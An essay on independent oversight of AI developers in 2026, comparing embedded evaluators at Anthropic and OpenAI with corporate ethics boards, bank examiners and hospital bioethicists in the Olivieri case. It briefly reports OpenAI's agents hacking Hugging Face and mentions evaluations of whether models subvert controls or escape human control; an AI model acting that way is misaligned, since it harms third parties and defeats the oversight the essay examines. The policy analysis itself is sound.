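Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI in March 2019, with four meetings planned for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met. Google had picked the members and could have ignored their advice, so the council had no independent authority once the appointments became embarrassing.

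Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, kept its board for longer and sometimes took its advice. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Soon afterwards, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned. Axon had paused the project shortly before they announced their resignations, amid widespread public criticism, so the resignations were at most part of the reason. Axon had kept the power to choose and announce products without the board's consent. Resigning drew a lot of attention to the members but removed most of the critics from the board.

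### The arrangements of late 2026

AI companies now give outside evaluators much more access. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them "ongoing, employee-like access". His pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), cites supervisors stationed in banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised something similar soon afterwards.

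Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment staff do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

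OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and involved four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give the fullest accounts of the terms.

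| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Anthropic has pledged ongoing access | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it develops them | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests, with more on request |
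| What the company can remove | Sensitive information in preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the reviewer can disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

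The companies chose all of these evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who will work on its premises, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality risks and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people before showing them its secrets, but nobody outside OpenAI reviews its refusals, so it would be hard to tell whether it had rejected someone as a security risk or as a likely critic.

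Goodfire's role is the least like a review. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves credit for declining, but the possibility of another offer would still be a conflict of interest.

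OpenAI's arrangements are much narrower than Anthropic's. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during training, testing and internal use, and will check whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. These questions are important, but OpenAI agreed to them in advance, and a serious problem elsewhere in the company might fall outside all four assessors' remits. Lilly's ethics committee had the same problem, because its remit covered research and the company's worst conduct was in marketing.

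Critics have complained most about access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face hack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly withdrawing.

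OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots therefore seem useful but well short of what Altman promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

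Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. It also means that Apollo can use what a worried employee says as a lead but can seldom publish it.

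The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging term in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but if it found that model much more deceptive than the public ones, it could not report that result publicly. OpenAI's directors would still learn of it, because the unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI's executives about access or redactions. This appeal process is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work is under review, but the committee is part of the same organisation.

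OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September included time to fix findings before they became public. Security researchers commonly give software makers this time because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. That reason is much weaker if the finding is that a model misled its users or that a company's tests were poor. A short, fixed limit on the delay would prevent a repeat of the Synthroid case, in which a drug company held up an unwelcome study for two years.

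### What METR has published

In early December 2026, Apollo's four months at OpenAI and Transluce's six weeks had barely begun. The best evidence of how such terms work in practice therefore comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic, some of which predate the October announcement.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about using the model. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

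Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR published two reviews, one of the original and one of the expected revision, and recommended that readers use the first. Lilly's ethics committee never published anything so critical of the company it advised. METR's criticism was also more specific than a general complaint about rigour, so outsiders can more easily see whether Anthropic does better next time.

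METR then examined a more sensitive subject, how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

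METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative for those conclusions. Readers could therefore check little of the basis for them. The report includes a table of the important evidence the evaluators could and could not discuss. Some of it was hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

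By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That pilot was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. The autumn assessment was about how fast Anthropic was progressing and why, which is close to being a trade secret in itself. A company can therefore redact only narrow categories of information and still remove most of the evidence, if the reviewer's question falls inside one of them.

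On the same day, METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had read a private version of the risk report, which was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In public, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI produced a large speed-up, but less than a doubling. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would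 have been more informative. This is the best evidence so far that outside reviewers can achieve something when they have both access and the right to publish. METR found that Anthropic's public account was more reassuring than its private one, and was able to make that known.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December and refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

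METR's two autumn findings were unlikely to do Anthropic much harm. The company agreed with the main estimate, which may even have appealed to investors when Anthropic sold its shares to the public two weeks later. METR also agreed with Anthropic in both reviews that the overall risk was low. A finding that a nearly finished model was too dangerous to use would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

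### The case for redaction

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because malicious actors could use part of it and because part is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. The first reason is sound, since a report that explained exactly how to get past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

The second reason given in White's letter combines a commercial concern with a safety concern. White describes the missing information as commercially sensitive and adds that it could accelerate other developers. If very rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing ways to make it faster is dangerous too. Anthropic would also lose money if competitors learned its methods. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so a reader cannot tell which was decisive. Anthropic itself also judges whether information falls into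 a protected category.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much as possible. She says nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator who announces only a verdict is asking people to trust a difficult scientific judgement. If the evaluator publishes the evidence too, other scientists can form their own view and check whether the work was done well. A company would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

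Cotra also thinks competitors should learn from these reports. Companies rarely share detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons, so safety techniques spread between them mainly through publication. This weakens the case for redacting how a developer monitors its models much more than the case for redacting how it trains them faster, which was the subject of most of the November dispute.

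Some evidence will have to stay secret, but more people could see it. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could repeat METR's analysis, as some medical journals required for company-funded trials. An arbitrator whom neither side employs could decide whether a disputed passage belongs to a protected category. Neither measure would reveal anything to a competitor, but both would slow publication and increase the number of people who might leak the evidence. These drawbacks are real but probably modest for a report that six METR employees and many Anthropic staff may already have helped to prepare or check.

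### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent evaluators, but they can still choose the evaluators and the terms.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outsiders to assess those risks. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally.

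SB 53 has a useful rule on redaction. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The rule covers documents the developer publishes to comply with the law, so it does not help an outside evaluator whose report the developer has cut. METR had to negotiate a similar right to disclose redactions. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue a developer must have for these rules to apply.

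New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it does not require outside audits. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks, to oversee large developers.

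The European Union goes further. Its AI Act places duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The companies send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary, without the sensitive parts.

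Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers matter more than the code's requirement to hire an evaluator, because a company cannot end them by letting a contract expire. But they largely concern models on the European market, and it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

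A company can use one document for several of these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says it is the company's official framework under California law and also covers its commitments under the European code. The framework is still OpenAI's own description of what it does. Illinois will be the first of the American states discussed here to require more than a company's own description, when its compulsory annual audits begin in 2028.

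### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government employees who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, since both groups work among the people they assess, read internal documents and can notice a problem long before it appears in a published account.

Federal bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. An American bank cannot refuse to let its examiners in or choose different ones. Examiners can question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. METR cannot give Anthropic any orders. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that seems right on the published terms. Anthropic would surely want to avoid the scandal that ending the arrangement would cause, but companies have accepted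 scandals before when enough money was at stake.

Bank examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank that released its own report would usually break the rules. The public can tolerate this secrecy because the agency that reads the report has the power to act on it. METR, by contrast, can publish its findings but has no power to act on them, so its influence depends on persuading readers. Redactions therefore harm METR's work more than secrecy harms a bank examiner's. The weakest arrangement would be a reviewer that must keep its findings secret and has no power to act on them, and Transluce comes close to this with its findings on internal models.

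Legal powers do not guarantee a good result. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Examiners can also come to see things as the bank they examine does. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its staff too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and claimed that her superiors had pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whose account was correct.

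The same could happen to embedded AI evaluators, and METR's staff start out closer to the companies than most examiners. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but Sah's experiments suggest that disclosure may do little to correct a bias.

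A serious counterargument is that people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have usually worked with others who build them, and a stranger to the field might miss the faults that matter. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argued at a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods as well as access. METR's criticism of the February report also shows that its ties have not made it uncritical, though a long stay inside Anthropic could influence reviewers more than a review of documents would.

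Banking offers some practical precautions. American agencies rotate the lead examiners at large banks, and for a year after senior examiners leave their agency, the law bars them from taking a job at a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols for assessors also mention cooling-off periods. METR has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it cannot remove. Regular rotation would be especially useful at Anthropic, because its evaluators may stay much longer than the six weeks or four months of OpenAI's pilots. The team would lose some knowledge of how the company works with each change of staff, so it would make sense to replace part of the team at a time.

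Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A good proposal would give evaluators a right of entry that the company cannot withdraw, which would make the comparison with banking more accurate.

### The missing power to stop the work

The biggest difference from biomedicine is that AI developers don't need anyone's approval before they start work. A research ethics committee can be timid, overworked or full of the researchers' colleagues, but a hospital is still not allowed to begin a study that the committee has rejected. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has the power to block a training run or the internal use of a new model.

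METR's arrangement at Anthropic removes some of the control that a company usually has over an adviser. Anthropic does not pay METR, cannot veto its reports and cannot hide that it has made redactions. But it still decides whether METR can keep working inside the company and which passages the public can read. The University of California gives its researchers firmer protection by barring funders from controlling publication.

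Compulsory approval would have to come early to be useful, because a review just before release would miss accidents like the Hugging Face hack. A reviewer might have to approve a large training run before it began, and then approve the resulting model before the company's staff could use it widely. Developers would object that this could set them back weeks against competitors who faced no such rule. That is a good reason to apply the rule to all developers, but the rule would not bind companies in other countries.

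Another objection is that an approver would have no agreed standards to apply. Cotra thinks the field first needs much more evidence about the risks and about what companies do to control them. However, research ethics committees have worked with fairly general standards for decades. American rules require them to decide whether a study's risks are reasonable in relation to its likely benefits, which takes a lot of judgement. Their task is easier in one way, because a clinical trial follows a written plan, while developers often change a training run as it proceeds. An approver could handle such changes by authorising the work in stages and requiring the developer to come back if it found something unexpected.

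An approval rule would also need to guard against the faults of the medical system. A developer that could choose and pay its approver could shop for a lenient one, as companies could with commercial review boards. A developer that controlled the approver's membership could replace the members after a refusal, as Elliott's hospital did.

A developer could create a weaker form of approval by contract, without waiting for a law. At Advanced Cell Technology, West gave up on a board veto because of the company's duty to its shareholders. Anthropic should have more room to agree to one because it is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh the public interest against profit. It could start by letting an evaluator who found a serious danger halt the use of a model for two weeks while the directors considered the evidence. The company could still decline to renew the contract,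 so a statutory veto would be much more secure.

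## Protection for bioethicists who object

An ethicist on a hospital's staff may learn of a danger to patients long before an outside reviewer. She is also easier to silence, because the hospital pays her and decides whether she stays. Rules protecting dissent let staff object, inside or outside the institution, without losing their job, pay or standing. Canadian bioethicists have argued about such rules since the late 1990s, when few publicly supported Nancy Olivieri in her dispute with the drug company Apotex at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children.

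### The deferiprone trials

People with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which overload their organs with iron. In the 1990s the standard drug for removing the iron was difficult to take. Olivieri, who ran the hospital's programme for such diseases, hoped that deferiprone would be an easier alternative. In 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with Apotex for a trial comparing the two drugs. The contract let Apotex control what they disclosed about the data until a year after the trial ended, a restriction that University of Toronto policy then allowed. Olivieri was also continuing an older study of deferiprone, which Apotex supported under a contract with no confidentiality clause.

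The first warning came early in 1996, when Olivieri concluded from the older study's data that deferiprone could lose its effect over time, which would let iron build up again. Apotex disputed this and saw no need to tell patients. The hospital's research ethics committee agreed with Olivieri that patients should know, and told her to change the consent forms. On 24 May 1996, when she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk.

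The university's dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, persuaded Apotex to resume supplying the drug, outside any trial, to patients who seemed to benefit. In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second risk, that deferiprone might be worsening liver scarring. She told patients and regulators despite further legal warnings. The dispute became public in August 1998, when she published her findings in the New England Journal of Medicine.

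European and American regulators later approved deferiprone for some patients whom the standard treatment did not suit, so doctors can reasonably disagree with Olivieri about the drug's value. But she had a duty to warn patients whether or not she was right, because patients have not given informed consent to stay in a trial if they haven't been told about a risk that the investigator has good reason to suspect.

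### Two inquiries

In September 1998 the hospital appointed Arnold Naimark, of the University of Manitoba, to review the affair. Olivieri and her supporters objected to the choice of reviewer and refused to take part. Naimark concluded that she had failed to report the second risk to the research ethics committee, and the hospital opened an investigation into her conduct. On 6 January 1999 it removed her as programme director without a hearing. It also issued what became known as gag orders to her and three colleagues who had supported her.

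The Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) commissioned a second, three-member inquiry. *The Olivieri Report*, published in 2001, found that Naimark had accepted incorrect testimony. The trials were over by the time Olivieri identified the second risk, so she had no duty to report it to the committee. The report also found that neither the hospital nor the university had given her effective support. The dean had asked Apotex in 1996 to stop its legal warnings, but they continued, and the university took no further action on them until early 1999. For much of this time, the university was discussing a very large donation with Apotex.

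Interested parties commissioned both inquiries. The hospital picked Naimark for the first, and CAUT, which commissioned the second, had already helped Olivieri negotiate with the hospital. But the second inquiry's account is more reliable. It heard from Olivieri and had much fuller documents, and Ontario's medical regulator, which neither side controlled, also cleared her in 2001.

### What the hospital's bioethicists did

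The hospital's bioethics department dated from 1991. In *The Development of Bioethics at The Hospital for Sick Children*, Ritchie, Turner and colleagues (2026) describe a department that had considerable control over its own activities and hiring and reported to a senior executive. Most of them work at the hospital, but they acknowledge the department's difficulties as well as its successes. In principle, the department's bioethicists were better placed to object than many bioethicists elsewhere.

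In *The Olivieri debacle* (2004), Françoise Baylis argued that the hospital's bioethicists and the rest of Canada's had been largely silent. She had been the hospital's first staff bioethicist under the founding director, and worked there from January 1991 to July 1993, according to a note to an article by Gibson, Baylis and Lewis.

By 1998 the director was Christine Harrison, and Mary Rowell was a more junior bioethicist. That June, the head of the hospital's research institute asked Rowell to find out how each side saw the dispute and to recommend how to resolve it. In late August she wrote to the hospital's president and to Alan Goldbloom, the vice-president to whom her department had originally reported. She set out the steps she thought necessary and told them that many people were dismayed that management was unresponsive and resisted mediation. The hospital did not resolve the dispute,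 and four months later it removed Olivieri.

According to Baylis, Harrison took no part at this stage and left Rowell to deal with the affair alone. Harrison never spoke publicly about the case, but she later sat on the fact-finding subcommittee in the hospital's investigation of Olivieri. CAUT's inquiry found that this investigation denied Olivieri due process. An employed ethicist can therefore end up helping to investigate the person who objected, which would make it hard to support that person.

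The University of Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics, to which the department belonged, also stayed out. Its director, Peter Singer (not the Princeton philosopher), declined to meet the second inquiry. He wrote that the centre had been involved through Harrison and Rowell, who he understood had already met the inquiry's members. The centre's policy was to take no position on specific issues but to let individual members do so. That may be sensible for a partnership of institutions with different views, but it left Harrison and Rowell, who worked for the hospital, to speak for everyone.

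Baylis knew of only one Canadian bioethicist, Schafer, who had publicly taken up Olivieri's cause. Schafer was a professor in Manitoba, so the Toronto hospital had no power over his job. He spoke at news conferences and helped raise money for legal bills. In a report for Olivieri's supporters, quoted in CAUT's *Independent Inquiry Needed in Olivieri Scandal*, he wrote that lack of government money was turning famous hospitals and universities into "pliable supplicants to corporate sponsors". He later proposed ending corporate sponsorship of university research.

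Baylis included herself in the criticism. She and others at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia had written to the hospital and the university in November 1998, but gave up after receiving unhelpful replies. She came to regard giving up as a mistake. She had also proposed a session on the case for the Canadian Bioethics Society's 1997 meeting, but the planners did not include it. The American society held a panel on the case the following year.

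### Rowell's reply

Rowell answered Baylis in the same journal. She wrote that she had always supported Olivieri and her colleagues, and publicly. She thought the problem was more that others had not listened than that bioethicists had been silent. Hospital administrators had often dismissed her efforts, as had some journalists, who perhaps wanted a more sensational story than she thought it right to give. She believed that sensational coverage would harm both Olivieri's cause and the interests of children in research.

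Rowell also rejected the suggestion that the Olivieri case had driven her out. Baylis had cited a press report that hospital executives treated Rowell so rudely that she considered resigning. Baylis also recalled Rowell telling a 2001 conference about unbearable stress and a lack of support, and indicating that she had no choice but to leave. Rowell wrote that another Ontario employer had offered her a challenging position, and that the case in no way caused her departure. She is the best authority on her own reasons, so it would be wrong to cite her as an ethicist who lost her job for objecting.

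Baylis responded that she had relied on the two inquiries, which disagreed about much else but both gave bioethicists a very limited role. She said she had left out nothing about Rowell relevant to her argument. She concluded that bioethicists will seldom succeed in speaking truth to power unless they learn to ask one another for support and provide it.

The two accounts disagree less than the exchange suggests. Rowell's August letter shows that she did object, in writing, to the people in charge, and that an internal objection achieves little if executives can ignore it. Guaranteeing her job would not have changed that, but requiring the hospital's board to answer her in writing might have.

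Other Canadian bioethicists besides Rowell have been in difficult positions. For *A Pilot Qualitative Study of "Conflicts of Interests and/or Conflicting Interests"*, Frolic and Chidwick (2010) interviewed 13 clinical bioethicists across the country about conflicts in their work. The participants said these conflicts significantly affected their personal and professional lives. The study is too small to show how common such conflicts are. It presents them as five composite cases, presumably to protect people in a small profession.

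### What protected Olivieri

Olivieri had several kinds of help that a hospital bioethicist would usually lack. For the first two years, the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, provided her lawyers. Their main task was to limit her legal risk, which did not always serve the public. At least once, she withdrew a summary of her findings from a conference after a warning from Apotex.

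The university's faculty association took up her case as soon as the hospital removed her. CAUT's president then invited leading blood specialists to Toronto, including David Weatherall of Oxford, a former member of SmithKline Beecham's ethics board. Weatherall and David Nathan of Harvard helped the university's president to broker a settlement, which Olivieri and the hospital signed at about two in the morning on 26 January 1999. It had four main protections:

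- **Reporting line.** She would report to the chief physician of another Toronto hospital, Michael Baker, who had supported her.
- **Money.** The hospital would pay up to $150,000 of her past expenses. If Apotex sued her over earlier events and the doctors' association refused to help, the hospital would cover her defence and any damages.
- **Freedom to speak.** The hospital cancelled the gag order and agreed to withdraw restrictions on the academic freedom of any university faculty member.
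- **Disputes.** The university's president would mediate disagreements about how to carry out the settlement.

The hospital had signed these terms, which were more specific than anything bioethicists have obtained for themselves. Yet in February, while Olivieri was working in Sri Lanka, the hospital cut off her telephone and pager and ordered her research staff to leave. The dean had to step in again. The signed agreement still helped, because it gave her supporters definite terms to invoke, but someone outside the hospital had to enforce it.

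Formal complaints were slow. Olivieri and four colleagues lodged grievances with the university in late 1998, but hearings did not begin until February 2001, because the two sides could not agree on a chair and then could not agree on a legal adviser. CAUT's inquiry recommended considering an automatic way to break such deadlocks. This matters because an employer can defeat a right of appeal by letting it stall.

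The four colleagues, Helen Chan, John Dick, Peter Durie and Brenda Gallie, defended Olivieri's right to warn patients and present her evidence, without claiming to know whether she was right about the drug. Baylis describes their legal fees, damaged health and lost research. Dick's team had recently discovered a new class of blood stem cell, but he was reluctant to hire people into such an unhappy workplace, and other laboratories took the lead.

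Koren, Olivieri's former collaborator, also wrote anonymous letters disparaging her and three of these colleagues, which he denied until the group obtained matching DNA from the envelopes. The hospital and university gave him a disciplinary hearing, with a lawyer and full access to the evidence against him. They found grounds for dismissal but imposed lesser penalties. He was entitled to that procedure, and Olivieri should have had it too.

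### Protections written for bioethicists

The Dalhousie group's letter of November 1998 was an early attempt to state what an employed ethicist needs. The group wrote that conditions of employment must never compromise a bioethicist's professional responsibilities. These included preventing unethical behaviour, confronting it when it occurs and, if other means have failed, drawing public attention to it. The group also argued that institutions must support bioethicists who speak out.

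The letter asserted a right to speak and a claim to the employer's support, but it was not binding on anyone and proposed no reporting line, fixed term or legal fund to help anyone act on them. The hospital's president replied that he was confident its policies supported the integrity of its bioethicists. After the Naimark report, the group wrote again, and the head of the research institute referred them to national research guidelines. Baylis says none of the replies addressed the substance of the letter.

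The Canadian Bioethics Society set up a taskforce on working conditions to make recommendations and write a model role description. In *Exploring a Model Role Description for Ethicists*, Chidwick, Bell and colleagues (2010) assessed the description against the work Canadian ethicists do, which includes much more than advising on individual patients. A broad description can be a modest protection, because if an ethicist's job covers only bedside cases, a manager can tell her that a research contract is outside her role.

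But the society does not employ hospital ethicists or license hospitals. Its model gives a bioethicist a reporting line, a fixed term or a right to speak only if an employer writes one into a contract. Bioethicists would have more bargaining power if the bodies that accredit hospitals required such terms. Accreditation Canada already expects hospitals to have resources for dealing with ethical issues, but this is much weaker than requiring them to protect the people who run their ethics services.

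In a 1998 report on the skills needed for ethics consultation, the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities urged hospitals to let consultants work without fear of job loss, reprisals or undue political pressure. Its 2014 code of ethics mainly lists consultants' duties, such as preserving their integrity, managing conflicts of interest and keeping confidences. An ethicist can cite the code when she refuses an improper request, and colleagues can cite it in her defence. However, the society cannot make a hospital reinstate an ethicist it has dismissed, and hospitals can hire ethicists who have never joined the society.

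| | What it offers | Does it bind the employer? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalhousie letter, 1998 | A statement of the right to speak out, publicly if necessary | No | The institutions referred its authors to existing policies |
| Canadian model role description | A broader definition of the job | Only if the employer adopts it in a contract | Chidwick and colleagues assessed it in 2010 |
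| American code, 2014 | Duties an ethicist can cite when refusing a request | No | Consultants use it as a professional standard |
| Olivieri's settlement, 1999 | A new reporting line, legal costs and freedom to speak | Yes | The hospital disrupted her work within weeks, and the dean intervened |

There is no well-known case in which one of the first three saved an ethicist's job. Some may have gone unreported, since a hospital that backs down has little reason to announce it. Olivieri, by contrast, got her settlement terms with the help of lawyers, a faculty association and two famous scientists, while newspapers followed the dispute.

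### Is there a duty to blow the whistle?

The Dalhousie letter implies that an ethicist must sometimes go public even if her employer forbids it. She has duties to patients, and her employment contract cannot cancel them because the patients never signed it. A hospital or company also gains public trust by having an ethicist. If she accepts that role and then conceals a serious danger, she helps to mislead the people who relied on her role. This applies to a private company as much as to a public hospital.

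Baylis called her article a search for heroes, which makes it less clear what she demands of bioethicists. She used the philosopher J. O. Urmson's account, in which a hero may either do her duty when fear would stop most people or do far more than duty requires. If going public was a duty, the bioethicists who stayed silent failed in it, but if it was more than a duty, they only missed a chance to be admirable. Baylis writes of a duty to speak truth to power, which commits her to the first view, at least in serious cases.

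The main objection is that people consult an ethicist because she keeps confidences. Ritchie and colleagues recount an anecdote that, on the day the Toronto department opened, someone put up a sign outside an operating room announcing that the ethics police had arrived. The department had to win staff over. Anyone on staff could ask for advice without a manager's permission, and Ritchie and colleagues understood that staff found the early bioethicists trustworthy and discreet. If doctors expected an ethicist to call a newspaper, they would bring her fewer problems, and she would prevent less harm.

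This is a good reason to keep the duty narrow. It could apply only when people face a serious danger they don't know about and the ethicist has already raised it with her managers, the board and any regulator. Doctors may similarly break a patient's confidence to prevent grave harm to someone else, and patients still confide in them. Not every institution insists on secrecy, either. Advanced Cell Technology consulted an ethics board whose members were free to criticise it in the press.

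Confidentiality also explains little of bioethicists' silence in the Olivieri case. By the autumn of 1998 the main facts were public, and most Canadian bioethicists had never worked for the hospital. They could have defended a researcher's duty to warn patients without revealing anything confidential. Baylis suggested they might have feared losing their jobs, damaging their reputations or being sued, but said she did not know.

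The hospital ethicists Paula Chidwick, Jill Oliver and Angel Petropanagos call the choice between obedience and heroism a false dichotomy. Replying on Impact Ethics, a Canadian bioethics blog, to Elliott's depiction of clinical ethicists as servants of their organisations, they proposed "adaptive leadership" as another way to bring about change. Heesters, in *How Legal Theory Could Save the Life of Healthcare Ethics*, also defends practising ethicists against the charge that they are compromised, partly by arguing that critics misunderstand their work.

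They are probably right about most of the job, which is helping people who want help. But an ethicist who works by persuasion still needs some recourse when executives refuse to be persuaded, as happened in Toronto.

### Tenure and the Markingson case

Elliott tested the protection of tenure at the University of Minnesota. In 2003 Dan Markingson, a young man with psychosis, joined a trial of antipsychotic drugs there funded by the drug company AstraZeneca. He had just avoided compulsory commitment to a psychiatric hospital on condition that he follow his treatment plan, so it is doubtful that he felt free to refuse. His mother, Mary Weiss, warned repeatedly that he was getting worse and tried to get him out of the trial. He killed himself in May 2004.

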